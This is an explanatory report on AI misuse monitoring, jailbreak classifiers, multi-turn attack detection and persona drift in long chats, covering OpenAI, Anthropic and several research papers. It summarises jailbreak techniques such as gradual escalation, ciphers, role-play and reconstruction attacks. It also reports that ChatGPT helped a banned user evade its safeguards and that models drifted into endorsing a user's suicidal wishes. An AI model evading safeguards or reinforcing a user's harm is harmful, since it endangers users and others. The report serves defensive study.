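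After the ban, the shooter used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. In September, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported an American journalist's finding that the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

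The monitoring therefore worked up to the first ban, but it failed at the decision about what to do next and again when the person came back. More accurate flags might not have changed either outcome.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral rules more flexible. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company treats the risk as imminent. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer, so it is unclear whether the new rules were in place before the shooting. Canada's AI minister then asked the company to recheck a year of flagged chats, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

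In October, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the company was fighting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so OpenAI made roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users. Outsiders cannot judge whether it made too many referrals or too few without knowing how many were justified and how many dangerous users it missed.

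OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the man, who denies guilt, was held for 54 days and then released with an electronic tag. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If this is true, it is a serious gap, since the meaning of a user's message can depend on what the assistant had just written.

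The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

### The privacy dispute

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argues that a duty to report what people privately type would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that a low reporting threshold could bring the police to people who have done nothing wrong. The logic behind such a duty would also cover emails, text messages and documents stored online.

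The base-rate arithmetic makes this objection stronger, because people planning an attack are far rarer than ordinary rule-breakers. If 90 out of 900 million users were planning one, the two checks from the earlier example, applied to users instead of chats, would flag 77 of them and about 9,000 innocent people. A human reviewer would then have to read the private conversations of everyone flagged, including novelists and people in distress, and decide which people to report.

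Geist thinks the government should judge OpenAI by whether it followed a sound process, and should require companies to publish their standards and the number of people they report. He doesn't ask companies to stop monitoring. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) wanted more than disclosure and urged ministers to act immediately to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms, after learning that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's chats several times. The two positions overlap, since a regulator would also need the numbers that Geist wants published.

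OpenAI replies that its reviewers have limited access to user data and work under confidentiality rules. It says that most enforcement stays between the company and the user, and that it goes to the police only when a risk is imminent and credible. Part of Anthropic's answer is to have a model read and summarise the chats, so that staff need to open far fewer of them.

Anthropic promises that Clio, when used for research, gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a particular person's behaviour. The promise doesn't cover safety work, which aims to find particular accounts. A user worried about being investigated has to rely on Anthropic's limits on who can see the results.

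*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) also questions how well Clio protects people's privacy when it is used for research. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could plant chats that made the published summaries reveal that person's illness. The attack worked for up to 65% of targets, and its confident answers were almost always right. The success rate fell as the total number of chats grew.

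Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 let three outside research groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes an audit in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. According to the appendix, attacks with planted chats are possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker wouldn't know when Anthropic was collecting chats or what the researchers were asking, and the planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review.

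Annamalai and colleagues answer that the outside researchers, or people they know, could have this information, and that the audit did not consider such an attacker. They also doubt that the volume of chats is much of an obstacle to groups that already run many automated accounts. Their experiment didn't include Anthropic's manual review or its real traffic, so it doesn't show that the attack would work on the live system. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, which would require an attacker to plant more chats but would not formally guarantee privacy.

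## 2025 to 2026: classifiers that read the conversation as well as the message

Account monitoring usually finds misuse after the assistant has replied, but a classifier can stop a reply while the model is still writing it. Microsoft published no success rates for the conversation filter it introduced against Crescendo. Anthropic has published far more about its classifiers that screen for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

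### How Anthropic builds a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that begins with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the assistant may and may not help with. For example, under the rules on chemistry, the assistant may list common medicines and explain school chemistry, but may not help anyone obtain or purify restricted chemicals. The permitted subjects matter because a classifier trained mainly on dangerous requests could learn to flag any mention of a chemical.

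A model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software adds variety by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, some spread over several turns. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors and train a language model on all of it. If a new danger appears, they can write a rule and generate examples without waiting for real attacks.

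Anthropic's original system used two classifiers, one for the input and one for the output. The output classifier scored the reply after every token and cut it off if the score passed a threshold, so a user might see the start of a blocked reply. To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. For instance, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on harmless conversations of several turns.

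When a score is high, a provider can steer the reply or warn the user instead of ending the chat. The shoe shop could replace a suspicious reply with a standard sentence about its 10% limit, which would barely inconvenience an honest customer. A provider can set a lower threshold for measures that inconvenience users less when the classifier is wrong.

A classifier that reads only the latest message can miss its meaning. Suppose a customer tells a shop's bot that "blue ribbon" will stand for 40% off. Several turns later, the customer asks for a blue ribbon on their order, and the bot confirms it. The request and the confirmation both seem to be about gift wrapping, so a classifier needs the earlier message to detect that the bot has agreed to a discount. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that set up codes like this, but their output classifier still read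 only the reply.

### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimate that 183 took an active part. Participants tried to make it answer ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak.

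By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. The researchers focus on universal jailbreaks because a beginner making a weapon would need help with many steps. In their simple illustrative model, each step has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

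The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. His objection is strongest for an attacker with scientific training who is stuck on one step, because the ten-step calculation is reassuring only about people who need help with every step.

Some of the highest scores came more from weaknesses in the automatic judge than from failures of the classifiers. The judge gave points for key facts, so participants scored well with very long answers or by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. The test also exposed an ordinary software bug that, for a time, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. This briefly made one report look like a universal jailbreak.

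The prototype refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. The researchers then trained smaller, less strict classifiers to recognise requests about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts worked on Claude without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real chats, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 chats, which is few enough to be due to chance. They also increased the computing needed by 23.7%.

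The 0.38 figure applies only to chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. Each subject added to a constitution brings more harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a Claude model protected by the classifiers. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. One of them had found a universal jailbreak. Another had come close, but had to supply parts of the last answer. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

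Successful participants used ciphers to disguise the replies, gave the model a role to play, or replaced sensitive words with innocent ones. Ciphers and word substitutions exploit the same weakness as the blue ribbon, since they make a reply look harmless to a classifier without the key.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic judge whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and used what it found to retrain them. But participants had only a week, and a serious attacker could spend much longer.

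### Judging the reply together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing revealed two general ways around the original pair of classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a request through a long, harmless text, such as a computer program, and has the model put them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply.

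These tricks also make the model less accurate. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. An attacker could therefore get past the classifiers and receive wrong instructions. But because the two attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts, somebody might find a disguise that reduces it less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the reply as it appears, together with the conversation that led to it. In the shoe shop example, it would have both the confirmation of a blue ribbon and the customer's explanation of the phrase. It can also catch reconstruction attacks, because the model often puts the pieces together only when it starts to answer.

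The researchers again paid people to attack each system. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the original pair, and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the original pair because a larger model had to process every reply.

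### A cheap check before a costly one

To save compute, the researchers had a small classifier read every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. If the small classifier flags a harmless question, the question gets a second check rather than an immediate refusal, so the threshold for flagging can be low.

The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and sent it about 10% of the traffic. Together they cost $1/3 + 0.10 \approx 0.43$ times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. A newer model and more efficient software brought the total to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's cost. But the larger classifier never reads what the small one lets through, so an attacker only has to fool the small one. To guard against this, the researchers set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier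 tests.

In the final system, a probe of the model's internal activity replaced the small classifier. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the activations at token $t$, $W$ is the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

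Training the probe was harder because each label covered a whole exchange. Two replies might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turned to weapons. Ordinary training would treat that paragraph as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which would push the probe towards a useless 50%. The researchers instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave each position in the text a weight:

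$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar{z}_k/\tau}}$$

In this formula, $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability, and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. If a text had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, the high-scoring one would get more than 99% of the weight. The probe would therefore learn mostly from the part where the danger appeared rather than from the harmless opening. The same weighting also heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

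When the probe's score is high, the larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The two tend to make different mistakes, and in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a combination of probe and classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which is another reason for the second check. A deploying company such as the shoe shop usually can't add its own probe, because it has no access to the activations of the provider's model.

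### What the successor achieved

The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with the cost of the original pair set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
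| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the fall in cost. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system costs roughly 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4, so a provider has little financial reason to leave it off.

The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is weaker because participants found so few jailbreaks. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

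Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for either of the two-stage systems. Experts outside the programme found some for the version with the small classifier, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic has run an invite-only programme for such attacks since May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

Anthropic tried the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first system, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the original pair of classifiers refused 0.073%, so the reduction was about a third. Some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks, in which case fewer than one in 2,000 requests were wrongly refused.

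### Keeping up with new jailbreaks

A classifier trained only once misses more jailbreaks over time. Piet and colleagues tested a fixed detector whose miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. To keep the detector current without paying people to label prompts, they had it label each week's new prompts itself, added those to the training data, and trained a new version. Nobody corrected the labels after the first month.

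With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, as low as retraining on correct labels did. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new one usually looked enough like the old ones for the current detector to label it correctly, and the next version of the detector could learn its new features.

The method depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of this data instead of a month, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. It missed 0.2% when it received correct labels every week. Retraining monthly from the same initial week of data raised the share of jailbreaks missed to 4.4%. When the detector mislabels a new jailbreak, the next version is trained on that mistake, and a longer gap between retrainings gives unfamiliar jailbreaks more time to accumulate.

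The detector also struggled with two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data. Of the prompts that obtained harmful replies, it caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. Active monitoring, which tries a suspected exploit on other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. It is too slow and costly to run on every message, but it could find new examples for training the detector.

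The dataset probably makes self-labelling look easier than it is in practice. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks came from only 76 JailbreakChat exploits, which the researchers sampled at random, weighted by votes, and paired with different harmful requests. The detector therefore processed many of the same exploits repeatedly. All the jailbreaks were single messages from 2023, whereas someone who escalates across turns may never use a fixed passage that a detector could learn to recognise.

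### Detectors for long conversations

Reading a long chat as one text takes a lot of computation because a standard language model compares every token with every other. A chat of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, or about 38 million pairs. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that processes each message separately, which leaves about 1.6 million pairs. A smaller network then compares summaries of the messages and can also use individual words from any of them.

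The researchers, from the security company Zscaler, trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless chats. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model doing the same job, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the researchers averaged the message summaries instead of comparing them, their detector caught only 75.6%, which suggests that the connections between messages help to reveal an attack.

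However, software generated about 55% of the attack conversations in the test, and the training data contained similar kinds of generated attacks, so the detector may have learned patterns that human attackers don't produce. It reads only the latest 24 messages, counting both sides, so a customer could define "blue ribbon" early and wait until the definition dropped out of range. Its false positive rate would also be far too high for the detector to be used to block chats on a large assistant, where harmless chats vastly outnumber attacks. The rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, because the test deliberately included harmless chats that resembled attacks.

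Another approach needs no training. In Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, a language model scores the latest message from 1 to 5, looks for escalation in the history, and judges whether its own previous reply could help an attacker. Leaving out an extra penalty for scores that keep rising, the method calculates the risk as

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)H$$

where $R$ is the score of the latest message and $H$ is the combined penalty from the history and the previous reply. The assistant answers normally if $F$ is at most 2, answers cautiously if it is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses if it is higher.

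Suppose the shoe shop's customer sends an order number, and the message scores 2. If nothing earlier looks suspicious, $H$ is 0, so $F$ is 2 and the bot replies normally. If the customer has been working towards a forbidden discount and $H$ is 2.4, the same message gives $F = 2 + 0.75 \times 2.4 = 3.8$, and the bot refuses.

Ma and colleagues tested this on two small open models with two automated attacks that adapt over several turns. The defence cut the attacks' success rate from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. In one test, removing the history check raised the success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%. Against one of the attacks, the defence refused at the first turn in only 18% of conversations on one model and 29% on the other. Most attacks became recognisable at the second turn.

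The extra checks took about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other, which is a long wait in a chat. Once the system refuses one message, it refuses everything else in the conversation. On a standard test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose by 2.8 percentage points on each model, but that test uses single messages, so it can't measure the effect of blocking the rest of a chat. If every turn had an independent 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would be blocked before they finished.

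### When more context makes detection worse

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe, an existing detector, on dialogue. GradSafe calculates a gradient, which describes how a model's internal settings would have to change to make a reply beginning with "Sure" more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so the detector scores a prompt by how closely its gradient matches theirs.

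The attacks included the 537 conversations from Scale AI's study of human attackers. The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless chat, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. With three user messages scored together, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless chats were machine-written and 0.76 when they were real. A threshold chosen on the machine-written chats wrongly flagged 9% of them and 91% of the real ones. Real users role-play, argue and ask about sensitive subjects, and some of the chats treated as harmless contained jailbreak prompts.

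The next table gives the AUC against real chats when the detector scored different numbers of user messages together.

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 | Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Adding context made detection worse on Llama. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless messages diluting the signal from the few that reveal the attack. But on Qwen, using the whole history worked slightly better than anything else, so dilution can't fully explain the results. A provider would have to choose the amount of context separately for each model.

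The detector often scored successful Crescendo attacks lower than ordinary chats. The user's messages in these attacks are polite and harmless on their own, and the harmful material appears in the assistant's replies, which the detector doesn't read. Adding more of the user's messages can't make up for the missing replies. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both sides of the conversation, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't report a separate success rate for gradual escalation.

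### The price of remembering

Earlier messages can also make an innocent person look suspicious. A curious customer might ask the shoe shop's bot how staff decide on exceptions, and later want to return a pair of shoes. Under Ma and colleagues' formula, if $H$ were 2.4, even a message with the lowest possible score of 1 would get a cautious reply, because $1 + 2.4 = 3.4$. An attacker could escape this history by opening a new chat, but an honest customer might not realise that the old chat was the problem.

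A provider can reduce this harm by letting a suspicious history trigger a closer check instead of a refusal, as Anthropic's two-stage system does when the probe score is high. It can also make refusals reversible, which Ma and colleagues suggest for general-purpose assistants. But when they removed the permanent block in their own test, the attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 5.2%, because some attackers continued after a refusal and succeeded.

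Adaptive attackers have beaten many published defences. Anthropic replies that finding a working jailbreak takes far more effort with classifiers in place, which gives the company time to respond. The only high-risk jailbreak against its final system took 30 hours to discover. Outside a test, an attacker would probably have triggered the classifier many times in those 30 hours, and Anthropic could have closed the account before they succeeded.

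## 2025 to 2026: long conversations that become unsafe without a deliberate attack

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This can happen even when the user isn't attempting a jailbreak.

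*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the post followed news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied the family's allegations, according to *OpenAI: ChatGPT update designed to put teen safety first* (2025).

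*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general announced on a single day in October. By 1 December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Lawsuits can't show how often long chats become unsafe, because they leave out the painful conversations that ended well.

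### How a distressed user can cause the same shift

A Crescendo attacker builds on the assistant's last reply and asks for slightly more at each turn. Someone in distress may do much the same without a plan. They might start by describing a bad week, then say that their friends don't understand them, and later that they would rather talk only to the assistant. A warm, agreeable reply fits each message. After 30 such replies, challenging the user would break a long pattern of agreement in the context.

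The same thing could happen at the shoe shop. Suppose a customer's wedding shoes are late, and the bot apologises. The customer describes how stressful the week has been, and the bot agrees that this is unfair. After several more messages, the bot says the shop should make it up to them and offers 40% off, which breaks the 10% limit even though the customer never asked for a discount.

Someone in distress is also unlikely to edit a message after a refusal, as Crescendo attackers do, so earlier warnings usually stay in the context. However, the harm can be harder to detect. A classifier can look for the specific forbidden material an attacker wants, but a vulnerable user may come to harm because the assistant keeps agreeing with them. OpenAI gives the example of someone who has gone two nights without sleep and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. The user doesn't ask for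 prohibited information, but in August 2025 ChatGPT might not have recognised the danger and might have reinforced the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

### How researchers measured drift

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied how far models move from their usual manner during a conversation. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, used three models whose internal activations they could inspect: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

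They asked each model to play 275 roles, including a reviewer, a jester and a ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies. They averaged the activations over the replies in which the model had taken on the role, and did the same for replies in its normal manner. The difference between the two averages is the "assistant axis":

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

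Here $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average for normal replies and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average across the roles. A new reply's position on the axis is $\langle h, v\rangle$, the sum of its activations $h$ weighted by the numbers in $v$, as in a linear probe. A high value means the model is close to its usual manner.

The researchers then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models drifted only slightly from their usual manner when helping with coding or writing, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models, whichever AI played the user.

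Length alone therefore doesn't explain the drift. The user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in their usual manner. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away from it. Earlier messages still matter because they affect what people write next, but the models did not simply keep moving in one direction.

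They could also recover. In one test, Qwen began by playing a broker who dealt in inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to its normal range and refused the next harmful question about half the time. This can be consistent with the Crescendo experiments, in which each earlier reply generally made compliance more likely. Lu and colleagues measured the model's manner, and a model can sound like its usual self while the context still makes a particular request easier to accept.

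Drift does not always lead to harm. In another experiment, the researchers put Qwen in various roles for one turn and then asked harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role mattered too, since "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" even though both were about equally far from the assistant end. A provider could reasonably use drift to decide which chats need a closer check, but many of the chats it flagged would be harmless.

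### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried "activation capping", which stops the model from moving too far from its usual manner. At each token, software applies this rule:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h,v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $\tau$ is 5 and $v$ has length 1. If the model's position is 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the software adds $2v$, which moves the position up to 5. The researchers set the threshold near the average position of normal replies and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

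Capping cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. A jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time after a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these tests, which probably makes capping look slightly better than it is.

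The 60% figure comes from prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, so it is weak evidence about gradual drift. The evidence on gradual drift is a handful of case studies. In one, Llama grew closer to a simulated user over many messages and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it responded to the user's distress by encouraging them to contact other people. In another, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen told the user they were not losing touch with reality. With capping, it didn't reinforce the delusion.

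The researchers replayed the same user messages with capping turned on, so the simulated users could not react to the better replies. A real person might have calmed down or pushed harder. The three models were also smaller than leading commercial ones and did not use step-by-step reasoning. The results identify a plausible cause of unsafe long chats but can't show how often ChatGPT or Claude drifts in this way.

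### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI first tried to improve how ChatGPT responded to distress in general. By October 2025, the company was automatically sending sensitive parts of conversations to models it considered better suited to them, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that after an update to GPT-5, the share of replies that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts related to psychosis and from 77% to 91% for those related to suicide.

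In May 2026, OpenAI announced two changes aimed at risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). The first was to train the model to recognise warning signs across a whole chat and interpret later requests in light of them. If a request then seems dangerous, the model should refuse the harmful part, try to calm the situation and direct the user to support.

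The second change carries some of that information between chats. Suppose a user writes angrily about wanting to hurt a former colleague, and the next day opens a new chat to ask how to find someone's address. The question is harmless coming from most people, and the new chat contains no sign of the threat. OpenAI deals with this in four steps:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the earlier conversation, called a safety summary.
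2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, separately from ChatGPT's general memory of the user.
3. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later chat, ChatGPT can take it into account.
4. ChatGPT then answers more cautiously, for example by withholding details or suggesting a safer alternative.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a safety summary, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long to consider it. The company hasn't published the time limit. The summaries could also help against an attacker who splits a request across chats, but for now they cover only self-harm and violence. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

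### What the figures show

OpenAI measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply before and after the changes, but it published only the improvements, not the original scores. It also doesn't say whether a 50% improvement means that the score rose by half or by 50 percentage points. Either way, a score can't exceed 100%, which limits how high the original could have been. The last column assumes that the improvements are relative, because percentage points would make that limit even lower.

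| Test | Improvement in safe replies | Highest possible starting score |
|---|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several chats, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several chats, harm to others | 52% | 66% |

A 50% improvement in long chats about suicide and self-harm means that the model had previously failed to give the intended reply at least a third of the time. The rate of intended replies could have risen from 60% to 90%, or only from 20% to 30%, which would leave a serious problem.

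OpenAI ran these tests itself and chose difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The results for several chats come from GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI has since released newer models.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more because a false summary could affect several later chats. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries contained a trivial mistake, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest scored 1. OpenAI didn't publish the distribution of scores or explain whether users can read and correct the summaries.

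### Limits for teenagers

OpenAI has stricter rules for teenagers, partly because they may be more vulnerable in these conversations. In December 2025, it promised "to put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". Since August 2026, users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18, have automatically received a teen version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about serious risks.

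The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports large gaps in protection, based on outside tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The teen version refused explicit sexual role-play, but it failed to direct users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Testers who registered as adults never got the teen version, even after they said they were 13.

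The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that some of these chats lasted an hour. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute suspected that alerts depended on the account's history rather than on how serious the latest messages were. If so, OpenAI's system could catch some risks that build up slowly but missed teenagers who were in immediate danger when they first wrote.

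In November, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Harm reported that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The share rose to 82% when the group used simple ways of getting around the safeguards. Both figures depend on the group's choice of prompts and its definition of harm, so the rate in real children's chats may differ. They suggest that deliberate evasion made harmful replies much more common, but that many replies were harmful without it.

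On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further limits and planned to start introducing them within weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. For users of all ages, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will not reconstruct them, whatever the reason for asking. People can still ask about the effects on victims and how to recognise warning signs.

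Other limits depend on what a user has recently discussed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that if recent chats contain signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI has not publicly defined those signs and says it is still working on how to recognise them reliably.

### Ending the conversation

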